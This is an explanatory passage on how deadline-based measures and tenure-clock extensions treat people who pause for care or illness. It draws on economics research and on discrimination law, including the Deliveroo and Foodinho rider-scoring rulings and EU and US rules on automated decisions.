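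In *Equal but Inequitable* (2016), Antecol, Bedard and Stearns collected the career histories of 1,299 assistant professors hired by 49 leading US economics departments between 1985 and 2004. They compared people who started at the same university before and after it adopted a gender-neutral policy. After adoption, men's chance of getting tenure at their first university rose by 19 percentage points and women's fell by 22.

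These widely quoted figures come from the working paper. The final version, Antecol, Bedard and Stearns (2018), covers hires from 1980 to 2005 and gives slightly smaller estimates of 17 points for men and 19 for women, according to *Equal opportunities?* (2018), an American Economic Association interview with Bedard. In both versions, the policies had no clear effect on whether men or women eventually got tenure somewhere.

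The working paper also gives the simple tenure rates behind the estimates:

| Group | Hired 1985–1994 | Hired 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, universities that adopted a policy | 29% | 36% |
| Men, universities that never did | 30% | 22% |
| Women, universities that adopted a policy | 26% | 17% |
| Women, universities that never did | 12% | 25% |

Compared with universities that never adopted a policy, men gained 15 points and women lost 22. These comparisons don't account for the actual adoption dates, but they are close to the main estimates. In them, more than half of women's relative loss comes from an improvement at universities without a policy. Each university hired an average of only four women in the two decades, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

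### Why the same extra year was worth more to men

If people lose different amounts of time to care, giving them all the same extension leaves them with different amounts of active time. Suppose the bookkeeping charity gives every new parent five extra months. A mother who cannot study for five months has 12 active months left and a 76% chance of finishing. A father who loses only one month has 16 left and an 85% chance. In The Conversation, the three economists made the same point about pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding, and argued that giving everyone the same extension is better described as unequal when their losses differ.

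Their proposed mechanism also involves where people submit papers. Tenure in economics depends heavily on a few top journals, which reject most submissions. When the tenure decision is close, a less prestigious journal is the safer choice. An extra year makes it less risky to try a top journal first.

Antecol and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each new parent has one paper. A regular journal accepts it 40% of the time, and a publication there is worth 0.2. A top journal normally accepts it 10% of the time, and a publication there is worth 1. In the year of a birth, the chance of acceptance at a top journal falls to 7% for a parent who loses little working time and to 3% for one who loses more. Antecol and colleagues treat the first case as typical of fathers and the second as typical of mothers.

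If there is only one year, both do best with a regular journal, which has an expected value of $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. An extra year changes the choice:

| Strategy over two years | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Try a top journal twice | $0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.10 = 0.163$ | $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.10 = 0.127$ |
| Try a regular journal twice | $0.08 + 0.60 \times 0.08 = 0.128$ | $0.08 + 0.60 \times 0.08 = 0.128$ |

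The father switches to top journals, while the mother comes very close to switching but does not. The extension doubles the expected value of his record and raises hers by 60%.

Both parents gain in this model, so it cannot by itself explain why women's tenure rate fell. For that, departments must also have raised their standard as men's records improved. A higher standard would hurt anyone whose record had not improved as much, including women and men without children.

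The publication records fit this explanation. Four years after their doctorates, men hired under a gender-neutral policy had published 0.41 more papers in the top five journals than men hired at the same university before the policy. By year seven, the difference was about 0.88. Women showed no clear increase. Bedard told the AEA that men seemed to submit to these journals more often from early on, because they knew they might have more time if they became fathers.

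However, the researchers did not observe the tenure standard, so they could only infer that it rose. They also had no data on births or on who stopped the clock. They did check some other explanations, and found that the share of women among new hires did not change after adoption and that a university's earlier characteristics did not predict whether it would adopt a policy.

The share of women who eventually got tenure did not clearly fall, because many who missed out at one university seem to have got tenure at another. But women took over a year longer to get tenure after universities adopted the policies, though this estimate is imprecise. Bedard also said that the vast majority of moves are to less prestigious universities.

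### Does the result hold elsewhere?

An earlier study, *Is the Clock Still Ticking?* (Manchester, Leslie and Kramer, 2013), found a more favourable pattern among 334 faculty members at one large research university. Those who had stopped the tenure clock for family reasons were 26 percentage points more likely to be promoted than colleagues with similar publication records who had not. The benefit was similar for men and women, and the extra year helped both to improve their publication records. But faculty who stopped the clock also earned about 3% to 4% less the next year, and differences in publications did not explain the gap.

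Both studies' findings can be right. Manchester and colleagues compared people who used the policy with people who did not, so they could not detect a higher standard that affected everyone. People who expected to succeed with one more year may also have been more likely to ask for it. The economics study measured what happened to all men and women after a policy began, which tests the policy's overall effect better, but it covers only one discipline.

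In a 2012 survey of US faculty in biology, biochemistry, mathematics and civil engineering, men and women who had stopped the clock took longer to get tenure, partly because the time to tenure includes the stopped year. There was no clear difference between the sexes, and the survey does not support the idea that stopping the clock gives men faster tenure. However, women who had stopped the clock were particularly unlikely to become full professors later, which suggests that a pause can still count against women after they get tenure.

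Li's findings support one part of the economists' explanation, that parenthood reduces mothers' working time much more than fathers', but they do not show whether extensions raise tenure standards. The effect may well be weaker in fields that depend less on a few journals, or where departments judge each candidate against a fixed standard.

Returning to mothers-only extensions is not an obvious solution. Antecol and colleagues found that such policies had small positive effects on women, but too few universities had them for long enough to give a reliable estimate. They would also exclude fathers who do most of the care. Bedard told the AEA that universities probably liked extensions because they were free, and suggested looking at measures that cost money, such as leave or reduced teaching. These give parents time to work or care before the deadline without extending everyone else's.

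### False claims and the burden of proof

Subtracting the time each person actually lost would avoid giving a full year to someone who lost a month, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate their pauses. If a bookkeeping student claims a five-month pause but studies throughout, she has 17 months to meet a 12-month target, and her chance of finishing on time rises from 76% to 87%. With a 36-month target, the same claim would raise her chance by less than one percentage point. A longer deadline therefore reduces both the gain from false claims and the harm from genuine pauses.

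The university that Manchester and colleagues studied required people to request more time in writing within a year of the birth or other event. The deadline stopped them from waiting to see whether their record was good enough before asking. The department chair, the dean and the vice provost all had to sign the request, so senior colleagues also learned about the person's family responsibilities.

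Stopping the tenure clock was associated with lower pay, but taking parental leave was not. Manchester and colleagues suggest that this may be because annual review papers showed changes to the tenure clock but not parental leave. They also suggest that evaluators may have suspected some men of using the extra year for research. An organisation can reduce the risk that disclosure lowers pay by having one office check the pause and send evaluators only the corrected deadline.

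Requiring strict proof can exclude more honest people than cheats. Suppose 100 students have had a genuine pause and another 20 falsely claim one. If the charity requires a doctor's letter, it stops 18 of the false claims but also refuses 30 honest students who have no letter because they never told a doctor they were looking after someone. That could be worthwhile if each false claim takes a scarce place from someone else, but not if it only gives the claimant a few more months of access to an online course.

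Automatic extensions spare people from having to explain or prove an illness or a bereavement. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) reports that, during the pandemic, 17 of 34 universities extended the tenure clock for all faculty unless they opted out. Another 13 required an application but approved it automatically, and the other four considered individual cases. But an automatic extension gives as much extra time to people who worked normally as to those who lost months. If the two groups compete for the same posts, this can repeat the problem in the economics departments.

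Organisations can also misuse pauses. Suppose an employment agency pays a provider for every client who finds work within 90 active days. Marc took 100 days, so the provider could count him as a success by recording a false ten-day pause. It could also mark a struggling client as paused and stop helping her without affecting its results. The agency could guard against both by asking clients to confirm the dates and checking whether the provider contacted them when they were ready to resume.

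## When is it fair and lawful to reward speed?

An active-time label leaves pauses out of the count, but an organisation may have good reason to include them, because delay costs money whatever its cause. While Leah looks after her father, the employment office may still be paying her benefit, and she still has to pay her rent.

Limited places make the case stronger. Suppose a classroom course has a waiting list, and students keep their desks when they pause. Over five years, a desk serves six students if each keeps it for ten months, but only four if each keeps it for 15 months. As with the ventilators, time itself is the scarce resource, and the people waiting may include carers too.

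Other arguments are based on time as evidence about the person. Skills may fade, so a nurse who returns after four years may be less able than when she left. A long gap may also predict weaker performance for unrecorded reasons. An employer with 300 applications and one recruiter may want to use even a crude sign of ability if it takes no effort to check.

### What a day of delay costs

An organisation can test these arguments by imagining the same person reaching the same result, equally well, but later because of a pause. If it would lose nothing from the delay, it is using elapsed time as a proxy for something else. Otherwise, the target should reflect the actual size of the loss.

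A deadline label seldom does. Suppose the office pays each jobseeker €40 a day and values a job at $V$. The value of an outcome on day $T$ is then

$$V - 40T.$$

Leah's 42-day pause costs the office €1,680, or €40 a day. Waiting from day 90 to day 91 also costs €40, yet under a 90-day label a job on day 91 counts for nothing. Jobs on day 1 and day 90 count equally, although the later one costs the office €3,560 more. A steady cost of delay is therefore a reason to count days, but not to impose a cut-off.

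Some deadlines exist outside the data. Suppose a school's only maths teacher leaves in August and it needs a qualified replacement by 1 September. A candidate who will qualify in January can't teach the autumn classes, whether illness or slow study delayed her. It is fair to choose someone who will be ready in September, because pupils would otherwise have no maths teacher. The school should still ask candidates when they expect to qualify instead of guessing from whether they have children. It also has no reason to treat the January candidate as a worse teacher when it next has a vacancy.

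Suppose the bookkeeping charity sends employers a list of its best graduates, ranked by how soon they finished. The employers want people who keep accurate accounts. The course is online and self-paced, so a student who pauses costs the charity almost nothing, and the charity already has everyone's exam marks. Ranking by speed fails the test because the charity is using speed in place of accuracy, which its exams have already measured directly.

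The classroom course falls between these cases. The organisers could offer a paused student's desk to someone else and give her the next free one when she returns. They could then count only the months she occupied a desk, since their concern is how long each student uses one.

### Do skills fade during a break?

Some of the best evidence comes from *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022), which studied Greek teachers who had to wait for the state to assign them a post. It used differences in waiting time that came from the assignment process and not from how well people taught. Each extra year without formal employment lowered the test scores of a teacher's later pupils by 0.05 standard deviations. The paper estimated that teaching skills decline by 4.3% for each year they go unused and grow by 6.8% for each year of teaching.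 At those rates, a two-year gap would cancel about 15 months of experience.

Studies disagree about whether general skills decline while people are out of work. *Time Out of Work and Skill Depreciation* (Per-Anders Edin and Magnus Gustavsson, 2008) compared Swedish adults' results on literacy tests taken four years apart. A full year out of work was associated with a drop of about five percentiles, though some of these people may have lost work because their skills were already declining. *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Jonathan Cohen, Andrew Johnston and Attila Lindner, 2023) followed unemployed people in Germany and found no evidence that their measured skills declined.

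In some jobs, even short breaks may matter. In a 2014 study of 188 heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, Jason Hockenberry and Lorens Helmchen found that each additional day away from the operating room raised patients' risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points. That is a good reason to supervise a returning surgeon's first operations. But the study compared breaks of days, so its result can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of a year's leave.

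None of these studies looks separately at people who left work to give care. They suggest that skill loss occurs in some skilled jobs but is small or absent in others, which is weak support for a general filter on employment gaps. At the Greek rate, a teacher would lose about 2% of their skill in six months away, which is probably much less than the ordinary variation between applicants.

The Greek study also comes closest to showing whether a gap predicts performance once active experience is known, because it separates years of teaching from years of waiting. Among those teachers, a gap did predict performance. But a modest average difference reveals little about an individual. Suppose applicants with a gap average two points less than others on a bookkeeping test, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. About 42% of the people with a gap would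 still outscore the average applicant without one. An employer that cannot test all 300 applicants could test those who meet its other requirements, and would learn far more than from their employment dates.

### Indirect discrimination and its justification

Employers and training providers may generally reward speed, but the law can require them to justify it. Indirect discrimination happens when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as a disability, at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In a case about delivery riders, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) set out the test that applies across the EU. The organisation must have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. A rule fails this test if a less harmful method would work as well.

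The US equivalent is disparate impact. Under federal employment law, a claimant must first show that a practice disproportionately excludes a group, such as people of one sex or race. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

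Neither test protects interruptions as such, so a claimant has to connect the interruption to a protected characteristic, usually sex, disability or age. EU law is stricter about pregnancy and maternity leave. Treating a woman less favourably because of either is direct sex discrimination, and an employer cannot justify it by business needs. In the Thibault case of 1998, a French employer assessed only staff who had been present for at least six months of the year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the employer could not deny a woman an assessment, and so a chance of promotion, because she had been on maternity leave.

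To see how the justification test applies to a deadline label, suppose the bookkeeping charity operates in the EU and funds only applicants who score above 72% on its 12-month model. That cut-off excluded every parent in the earlier example. If most of those parents are mothers, one of them could claim indirect sex discrimination.

She should compare the charity's decisions as well as its labels. In the training data, 70.5% of parents and 75.3% of others finished on time. The ratio of these rates is 0.94, well above the 0.8 that US agencies use as a rough warning level. A lawyer who checked only the labels might see no problem, even though the gap is about five points and the charity's cut-off excludes every parent.

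The charity then has to state an aim beyond wanting people who finish within 12 months, which only repeats the rule. Finding capable students is a legitimate aim, but the label serves it poorly, because exam marks or active time would measure capability better and exclude fewer parents. The label fits more closely if the aim is to support students before a grant expires in month 12, but the charity would still have to explain why it could not ask the funder for an extension or reserve money for students who need longer. It could hardly argue that it has no dates for students' pauses if it never asked for them.

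### The Deliveroo ruling

The best-known legal test of a score that ignored interruptions concerned the food-delivery company Deliveroo. Until 2 November 2020, its riders in Italy could reserve work sessions for the following week every Monday, but riders with higher scores could start booking earlier. According to Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, the difference in available work was large:

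| Riders | Booking opened | Hours Prisco said a rider could book |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15% | 11:00 | As many as 40 |
| Next 25% | 15:00 | 13 to 17 |
| Remaining 60% | 17:00 | One or two |

Deliveroo calculated the score from two measures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation rose when a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when demand was highest. Riders had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, so someone at home with a sick child lost points.

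Three unions from the CGIL confederation took Deliveroo to court in December 2019. The company replied that booking was optional, that riders were self-employed and that a rider who did not want to work could log in and deliver nothing. It also said that it did not know why riders missed sessions and did not want to know. Purificato (2021) notes in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* that the unions called this "blindness" while the company called it "unconsciousness".

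In an order dated 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) ruled against the company. The judge, Chiara Zompì, found that the system treated a rider who skipped a session for a trivial reason the same as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. She wrote that treating such different situations alike is typical of indirect discrimination. Her formal finding concerned strikers, because the unions had brought the case under a law that protects personal beliefs, which Italian courts take to include union activity. But she said the same reasoning applied to illness, disability and the care of children.

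Deliveroo's own witness weakened its defence by saying that the company corrected a rider's score in two situations: after an accident that prevented the rider from continuing and after a site crash. In those cases, a program either simulated attendance or removed the missed session. The judge concluded that the company could take the reasons for an absence into account when it wanted to, and had deliberately chosen not to in other cases.

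The company also failed the justification test. It argued that recording missed sessions was legitimate because riders were self-employed, but it offered no concrete evidence that its method was appropriate and necessary, and it never explained exactly how it calculated the scores. The judge objected because riders with a lawful and documented reason had no way to have an absence excused, not because the company rewarded riders who cancelled early.

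The judge ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 in damages to the unions, not to individual riders, and to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. She did not order Deliveroo to change its algorithm, because the booking system had already ended, although *Italy*, a summary from the International Organisation of Employers, states that the court did so.

The same summary quotes Matteo Sarzana, Deliveroo's general manager in Italy, who disagreed with the decision and said that "not a single case of objective and real discrimination emerged" during the trial. He had a point, because the evidence did not establish how many hours ill riders had lost. But the law allows a union to challenge a rule that could put protected workers at a disadvantage without naming a victim. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory'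 rider-ranking algorithm* carries a statement in which a company spokesperson said the ruling concerned a "historic optional booking model" that Deliveroo no longer used anywhere.

Legal experts quoted in Vice's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used Discriminatory Algorithm* stressed that a company can be liable even if its algorithm discriminates unintentionally. NIdiL CGIL's handbook for union officials, *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), reports that the Bologna appeal court rejected Deliveroo's appeal on 14 December 2023. NIdiL CGIL is the national union for non-standard workers, and its Bologna branch was a party to the case.

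Deliveroo's score measured continuity, not the time to an outcome, so the ruling does not make deadline labels unlawful. Deliveroo might also have had a better justification than many users of deadline labels, if it had produced evidence for one, because a missed session can delay customers' meals, whereas a student who graduates a year late may not inconvenience anyone. The judge's reasoning about excuses applies more easily to deadline labels. A college that removes missionaries from its graduation rate, but not students who leave to nurse a parent, excuses some absences and not others, as Deliveroo did. US reporting rules allow a college to remove the missionaries but do not require it to, so a college that copies the distinction into its own model does so by choice.

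### Deliveries in 28 days, and limits on sick leave

The Palermo case involved a measure closer to a deadline label. Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, gave riders an "excellence score" that depended partly on how many deliveries they had made in the last 28 days. A higher score again let riders book earlier. Suppose a rider usually makes 80 deliveries in 28 days but is ill for 14 of those days. She makes 40, the same as a healthy rider who works at half her pace, so this part of the score is the same for both.

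The judge, Fabio Montalto, found indirect discrimination against riders disadvantaged by their family situation, age or disability. Foodinho argued that sessions rarely filled up, but Montalto replied that a rare disadvantage is still a disadvantage and that choosing one's hours first is valuable in itself. The company said the score protected riders by giving them fair access to work and claimed no business need for it, so he had no competing interest to weigh against the harm. As in Bologna, the unions identified no individual victims, so the case is evidence of how the law applies but doesn't show how large the effect is.

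Italian courts have applied similar reasoning to a rule that lets employers dismiss workers whose sick leave exceeds a set number of days. A judgment from the Corte d'Appello di Palermo (2025) cites a 2023 decision in which Italy's highest court held that applying the ordinary limit to a disabled worker is indirect discrimination, because disabled people are more likely to be ill. The lower court in the Palermo case accepted that principle but still rejected the worker's claim.

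In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took a more qualified view in the Pauni case. It held that a uniform limit on sick leave can be lawful if it goes no further than necessary and does not prevent an employer from making reasonable accommodation (an adjustment for the worker's disability). A deadline label with no exceptions could be hard to defend under the second condition.

On the same day, in Bervidi, the Court extended protection to some carers. An Italian station worker had asked for fixed hours so that she could look after her severely disabled son. The Court ruled that the ban on indirect disability discrimination covers an employee who is at a disadvantage because she cares for her disabled child. Her employer must make reasonable accommodation for her unless this would be a disproportionate burden. The ruling most clearly helps parents like her. Leah would have to argue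 that it also covers a daughter caring for her father, and that his stroke left him disabled and not just temporarily ill.

### The US guidance on gaps

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against discrimination at work. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), it gives the example of a chatbot that rejects every applicant who mentions a significant employment gap. If someone stopped working to have medical treatment for a disability, the chatbot may screen her out because of that disability. This is unlawful if she could do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation where the law requires one.

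An employer can't answer such a claim just by showing that its tool is accurate on average. The EEOC says that a validated test may still be wrong about a particular disabled person, and that comparing group averages does not fix this because each disability is different. It also says that a timed keyboard test will not accurately measure the knowledge of an applicant whose limited dexterity slows her typing, and that the employer may have to let her answer aloud or give her more time. But an employer does not have to lower its production standards. A warehouse that really needs each worker to pack 100 parcels an hour can require that speed of everyone, but it must still consider equipment that would help a disabled worker reach it.

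The EEOC took the guidance off its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. The guidance was never legally binding, and removing it did not change the law it explained, the Americans with Disabilities Act. A rejected applicant can still make the same argument in court, but can no longer cite the guidance as the agency's current advice.

The Act would help Leah less. It bars an employer from rejecting her because of a relative's disability, but does not entitle her to an adjustment so that she can give care. She could instead challenge a gap filter as indirect sex discrimination, but she would probably get less help from the government than she would have before April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The disparate-impact test remains in the employment statute, so workers can still bring their own cases.

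### New rules on automated decisions

California, by contrast, has had regulations since October 2025 that spell out how its employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, which could help a rejected applicant show how a filter treated people with gaps. Courts may also consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. Under the regulations, tools that measure reaction time or rank applicants by availability may discriminate against disabled people. The regulations do not make a career gap a protected characteristic, so an applicant still has to connect the gap to one.

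The EU's AI Act classifies many of the systems described in earlier sections as high-risk, including those used for hiring, college admissions and credit scoring. Their developers must check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For a 12-month completion label, that should mean explaining whether it measures ability or only when someone finished. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

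The EU's platform work directive covers companies like Deliveroo and Glovo. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It entitles workers to know the main factors in an automated decision and how much each one counts. Platforms must review the effects of their systems, including on equal treatment, at least every two years. Workers can also ask for a human to explain and review decisions that significantly affect them.

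Italian unions had already won part of this under national law. NIdiL CGIL reports that in December 2025 a Palermo court upheld a ruling that Foodinho had broken the law by not telling unions how much each factor counted in its riders' scores. The judge held that a general description was not enough, but did not require the mathematical formula. With the weights, a union could calculate how far a two-week illness lowers a rider's score.

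Courts may decide data protection and contract cases without examining the target itself. The AMAS ruling depended on advisers' control over the scores, and the surviving nH Predict claims depend on what the insurer promised. Under discrimination law, once a claimant has shown a disadvantage, the organisation has to explain why it rewards speed.
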